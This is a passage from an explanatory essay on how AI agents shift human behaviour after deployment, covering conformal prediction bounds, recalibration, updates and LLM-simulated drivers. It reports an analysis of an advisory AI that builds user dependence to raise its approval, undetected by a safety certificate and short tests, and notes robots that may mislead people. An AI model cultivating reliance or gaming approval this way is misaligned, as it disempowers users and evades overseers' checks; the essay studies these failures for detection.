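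Another reply is that agents can use influence to correct people's mistakes. Tian and Tomizuka want robots to help people's mental models match reality more quickly. Researchers can measure this by asking people to predict the robot's next move before and after working with it. Predictions should improve after a robot arm has taught someone about its inertia. They probably wouldn't improve with the unpredictable drone, because its method works by leaving people unsure of what it will do. Sagheb and colleagues themselves write in the 2022 paper that such robots may "mislead" humans.

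But a robot can also teach people something true for its own benefit. Drivers who repeatedly meet a car that never yields will learn to predict it accurately, and the car will get the right of way every time. Trust ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people who don't notice that a robot is influencing them have no reason to trust it less. It matters more whether the robot's reward includes people's gains. In the doorway example, the person shares the extra points when the robot insists on turning clockwise, but the simulated car that merged in front of people earned its reward by slowing them down.

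## How to keep predictions calibrated after deployment

People may adapt to an agent in ways its makers didn't foresee, no matter how it was trained. A company therefore has to keep checking the agent's predictions after deployment. If the predictions get worse, the company can widen the agent's safety margins, but it also needs tests that show whether the agent caused the change.

### Why testing beforehand can't reveal the shift

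Suppose a company films pedestrians in two towns before sending delivery robots to either. In both towns, 80% of people step aside for a courier's trolley. Three months after the robots arrive, 30% step aside for them in one town and 75% in the other. A test that used only the footage would have given the same result for both towns. More footage wouldn't have helped, because the towns differed in how people would respond to robots they hadn't met yet.

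Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses a similar problem with an AI that can only give advice. In this model, a fraction ε_t of what a person does in round t follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. The fraction changes with each message:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A safety certificate issued at deployment limits how far any one message can move the person's behaviour from what they would do alone. The limit is the current value of ε, the share of behaviour that follows advice. A message can affect only that share, so it always passes, even if ε rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and a message can have ten times as much influence as before.

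In Oberman's example, whether the AI has a reason to build reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. The AI receives approval in every round, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. A message that builds reliance is less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If the person starts with no reliance, the message also adds 0.01 of approval in each later round, with every round counting 5% less than the one before. Over a 15-round session, these later gains total 0.097 for the first such message, so the AI gets more approval by just answering. Over 16 rounds they total 0.102, so the AI gets more approval by building reliance. A company that tested the AI in 15-round sessions would see no sign of this. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour followed its advice.

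The certificate fails partly because its limit rises with ε. A fixed limit would detect the increase, but the company would have to keep measuring ε after deployment. Oberman proves that a fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that resetting the AI's influence often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already taken. The model also assumes that no message can lower ε directly, so it leaves out people who become suspicious of a flattering adviser.

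### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound that a stated share of cases, called the coverage, will fall within. Suppose a robot predicts how close each pedestrian will come, and the error is how much closer they come than predicted. The company records the errors from 99 encounters, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the 90th as its bound. At the next encounter, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the bound. In general, for n past errors and a target miss rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The coverage holds even if the predictor is poor, but the bound will then be wide.

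The method assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if people now come closer to the robot than they did when the company recorded the old errors.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 cm. The 90% bound is 1.28 standard deviations, or about 26 cm. People then learn that the robot always stops, and they come 10 cm closer on average, which shifts the errors by half a standard deviation. The old bound is now only 0.78 standard deviations above the average, so the miss rate rises from 10% to about 22%. Someone watching the street might not notice that people are coming 10 cm closer.

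### Adjusting the bound as errors come in

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the bound after every prediction. The agent keeps a working miss rate α_t, which it uses to choose the bound, and updates it like this:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The error indicator err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next bound. A hit raises the rate by 0.001, so the corrections balance when one prediction in ten misses.

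The method guarantees that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, and the guarantee holds whatever process produces the data, even if people are reacting to the agent. Summing the updates shows that after T predictions, the number of misses exceeds the target by (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ. The working rate can't fall far below 0, because the bound then becomes infinite and nothing can miss it, or rise far above 1, because every outcome then counts as a miss. So if the rate starts at 0.1, there can be at most about 11 more misses than the target or 90 fewer. That puts the miss rate within 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 meetings, but after 1,000 it could still be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

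The correction also lags behind changes in people's behavior. To restore 90% coverage in the pedestrian example, the working rate has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.037. At first it falls by only about 0.001 per meeting on average, so the miss rate takes roughly 100 meetings to drop from 22% to 12%. A larger γ would speed this up but make the bound fluctuate more.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. For example, if a fifth of pedestrians are children, a robot's bounds could fail for 4% of adults and 34% of children and still meet a 10% error target. An infinite bound also counts as a success, but a robot using one could never move. A company should therefore track how often the bounds fail, for whom they fail, and how wide they are.

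### When the agent's own plans change how people move

A robot that uses a bound to plan its route can make the bound wrong. A wider bound makes the robot keep further away from people, who respond to the extra space, so the recorded errors no longer apply. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this kind of induced shift endogenous distribution shift. They simulated vehicles that steer around each other and compared setting the bounds once with resetting them over four rounds, using the same total amount of data to set the bounds in each method. In the table, all three vehicles used bounds with a target miss rate of 10%.

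| Method | Bounds missed | Runs with a collision | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds set once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Bounds reset each round | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Bounds reset and predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

When there were two vehicles and only one used bounds, setting the bounds once had the opposite effect. The bounds missed 0.3% of the time, against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using them was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. An induced shift can make an agent either too bold or too cautious. Recalibrating didn't stabilize the bounds permanently. They began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran the three-vehicle simulation for more rounds without retraining the predictor.

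In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the bound valid each time the plan changed. They simulated a car that plans five seconds ahead and a pedestrian who veers away from it. The car's predictor assumes that the pedestrian will keep walking straight. After every 1,000 runs, the researchers calculated a new bound with a 90% coverage target, and the car made a new plan.

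They added an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan:

new bound = bound needed in the latest runs + κ × change in the bound

The constant κ is the most the errors can grow for each metre of change in the bound. Suppose κ is 0.5, the current bound is 2 metres, and the latest runs needed only 1 metre. If the car cut the bound straight to 1 metre, it would drive closer to the pedestrian, who might then veer further than before. The rule instead gives a new bound of 1.33 metres, which is the 1 metre needed plus 0.5 × 0.67 metres to allow for the 0.67-metre change in the bound.

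Bounds calibrated only once had coverage close to zero. Recalibrating after every round without the allowance also gave near-zero coverage in the early rounds, but coverage recovered once the plan settled. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target throughout while the bound shrank, so the car could take a better route.

The car can avoid hitting the pedestrian even when coverage is near zero, because the simulated pedestrian veers away from the car and a large prediction error can leave more room. Someone who exploits the car's caution would cause errors that leave less room. The method also needs a first bound that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly people react, which would be hard to establish for real pedestrians.

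The simulated pedestrian also has no memory and behaves the same way for as long as the plan stays the same. The regulars on the delivery robot's street kept changing their behavior for weeks while the robot's stopping rule stayed fixed. A company that recalibrated only when it changed the plan would miss these changes.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) calculates how much more data a company needs when people react strongly to its predictions. It measures the strength of the reaction by L, defined so that if two predictors differ by a distance d, the probability of any event differs by at most L × d between the data they produce. When a company retrains until the predictor settles, the feedback multiplies a small estimation error by up to 1/(1 − L). Halving an error takes about four times as much data, so keeping the same accuracy takes about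 1/(1 − L)² times as much, which is 4 times if L is 0.5 and 100 times if L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such setting unless its bounds are too wide to rule anything out. This is a worst-case result, so a particular company may do better, but it can't count on more data to solve the problem.

### Why calibration is not enough

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove the last result with two settings that are nearly impossible to tell apart. In one, an event is always 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%, and in the other it is always 1 point less likely, down to a minimum of 1%. If a company starts with a forecast of 50% and retrains on plenty of data, after 49 rounds its forecast will reach 99% in the first setting and 1% in the second. Until then, each forecast is off by only 1 point, so a calibration check would barely detect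 a problem.

If making a forecast instead made the event exactly as likely as predicted, any forecast would be perfectly calibrated, even if people would be much better off with a forecast of 1% than one of 99%. The self-confirming crosswalk predictions are a milder case.

Oberman's example of driving directions shows how a person can end up worse off while predictions about them improve. Someone asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later, they can't work out the route alone. If the assistant always states the true probability that the person will follow its advice against their own judgment, it is calibrated both when that probability is 5% and when it reaches 95%. The predictions become more certain as the person becomes more dependent, so a company that rewarded accuracy would also be rewarding dependence.

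To detect this, a company has to measure how people are doing as well as how predictable they are. It could record how long pedestrians wait at a crosswalk, or ask people to find their way without the assistant. It would also need to compare them with people who haven't used the agent, because a well-calibrated forecast doesn't show what would have happened without the agent.

### Updates that break people's mental models

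An update that corrects an agent's model of people can also make those people's expectations of the agent wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who work with it perform worse.

Suppose an AI advises a clerk on 100 cases. It gets all 70 easy ones right but only 10 of the 30 hard ones. The clerk has learned this, so she accepts its advice on the easy cases and works out the hard ones correctly herself. The AI alone gets 80 cases right, and together they get all 100. An update then raises the AI's score to 90, with 62 easy cases right and 28 hard ones. The clerk still works out only the hard cases herself, so she accepts eight new mistakes on the easy ones and the team's score falls to 92.

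Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the updated AI still solves the 10 hard cases it solved before, its compatibility is 72 out of 80, or 90%. They also proposed a training method that penalises new mistakes more heavily, with some loss of overall accuracy. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues later found, in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), that retraining can create new mistakes even when the data haven't changed, because training is partly random.

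This measure suits an AI whose answers are right or wrong. It is harder to apply to a car's driving style, because people may rely on a habit that was never correct in any formal sense, such as the way Waymo's cars waited at crosswalks before the company made them more assertive. Before such an update, a company could list the habits that people rely on and check which ones the new version would change. It could also tell people about the change, though passers-by are harder to reach than customers.

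An update also makes the company's calibration data out of date, since the recorded errors come from people responding to the old version. It is therefore safest to use wide bounds just after an update, even if the new version did better in every test. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* found that researchers who propose adaptive systems rarely specify how to validate, activate or withdraw an update. Withdrawing an update does not return people's expectations to what they were before it.

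### Tests that can reveal an induced shift

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* recommends a shadow test, in which a new forecaster makes predictions alongside the current one without controlling anything. The test can reveal faults before they do harm, but it can't show how people will respond to the new forecaster, because they are still responding to the current one.

A staged release can help show whether experience with the robots has changed how people behave. Suppose a company introduces its robots in one district in March and in a similar one in June. In June, both districts have the same weather and the same software, but people in the first have three months' experience of the robots. If 45% step aside in the first district and 75% in the second, experience is a likely reason for the difference. If the figure is 60% in both, the company should look for a cause that the districts share.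 It would need footage of both districts from before March, in case they already differed. Some people will visit both, which makes the difference look smaller. The comparison can also mislead if the first district has so few robots that people rarely meet one and have little chance to learn.

The company can also vary the agent's policy at random, within safe limits. For example, some robots could slow down 3 metres from a pedestrian and others at 5 metres. If each robot's policy changes from trip to trip, the comparison shows only people's immediate reactions, because they can't learn which policy to expect. To measure what people learn, the company would have to keep one policy in each neighbourhood for months.

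Such tests need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% in the share of people who step aside, the company would need about 1,100 meetings under each policy. It would need more if the same people appeared repeatedly, and many neighbourhoods if it assigned policies by neighbourhood. Even so, these tests are the most direct way to learn how people's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. Lucas argued that data from a single policy can't show this.

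Both tests have to run long enough for people to adapt. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, only 11 observed people and an AI beyond a single episode, only 7 had both sides adapting, and only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person. The reviewers selected works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so these figures don't estimate how common long studies are in the field. But they suggest that there is little evidence on the kind of change a company most needs to predict.

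### Simulated people as test subjects

Testing agents on real streets takes months and can put people at risk, so engineers would like to test them on simulated people first. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how a crowd would respond to each new plan and uses the results to recalibrate a robot's prediction bounds, so the quality of the bounds depends on how closely the simulated crowd matches a real one.

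*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) points out that simulated drivers usually either replay recorded movements, so they can't react to the automated car, or follow simple models that misrepresent human driving. Neither kind can report how an encounter with the car felt.

Scarì and colleagues tested a well-known car controller, which chooses its actions by predicting how a human driver will respond, on 20 real drivers in virtual reality. The drivers thought they were merging only with each other, but in half of the trials the other car was automated. About 3% of merges with the automated car ended in a collision, compared with 1% of merges between people, a difference that could be due to chance. The drivers looked significantly longer at the automated car, which may mean they found it harder to understand,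 and they felt safe less often after merging with it. If the researchers had tested the controller on drivers simulated with its own prediction model, its predictions would have looked better than they were.

Language models could be a more flexible substitute because they don't need to be fitted to each new situation. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a simple merging task. Two cars approach the point where their lanes join, and neither has the right of way. The drivers can speed up or slow down but can't steer. In each trial, two separate copies of the same model drove the cars, each choosing a new acceleration plan every second. The study compared 110 trials of each model with recordings of pairs of people.

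| Measure | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap was almost the same as people's, but it crashed nine times as often. The average leaves out the trials that ended in a collision, so it doesn't reflect the model's worst driving. A company that chose its simulated drivers by their average gap would pick Gemini and then blame its automated car for many of the crashes. If it used o3 instead, it would test the car on simulated drivers that leave more than twice as much room as people do.

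Like people, both o3 and Gemini were more likely to go first when they were on course to arrive first. But for the same projected lead, people are less likely to go first when they are in the faster car, while Gemini was more likely to, and relative speed had no clear effect on o3. Removing the model's previous plan from the prompt gave o3 the human pattern but made Gemini less like a human driver on other measures. So a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

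Newer models may do better at this task, but it doesn't test what matters most for induced shift. Each model merged only with a copy of itself, and drivers carried over nothing they had learned from one trial to the next.

Researchers could test whether simulated people learn as real people do by giving both groups the same series of encounters with an agent and comparing how much each group changes from the first encounter to the last. The test should include an agent whose policy changes partway through, because a simulation fitted to one policy might reproduce how people learned that policy but fail to predict how they would respond to another. Until simulated people pass such a test, they are better suited to finding an agent's faults than to certifying that its predictions will stay accurate.
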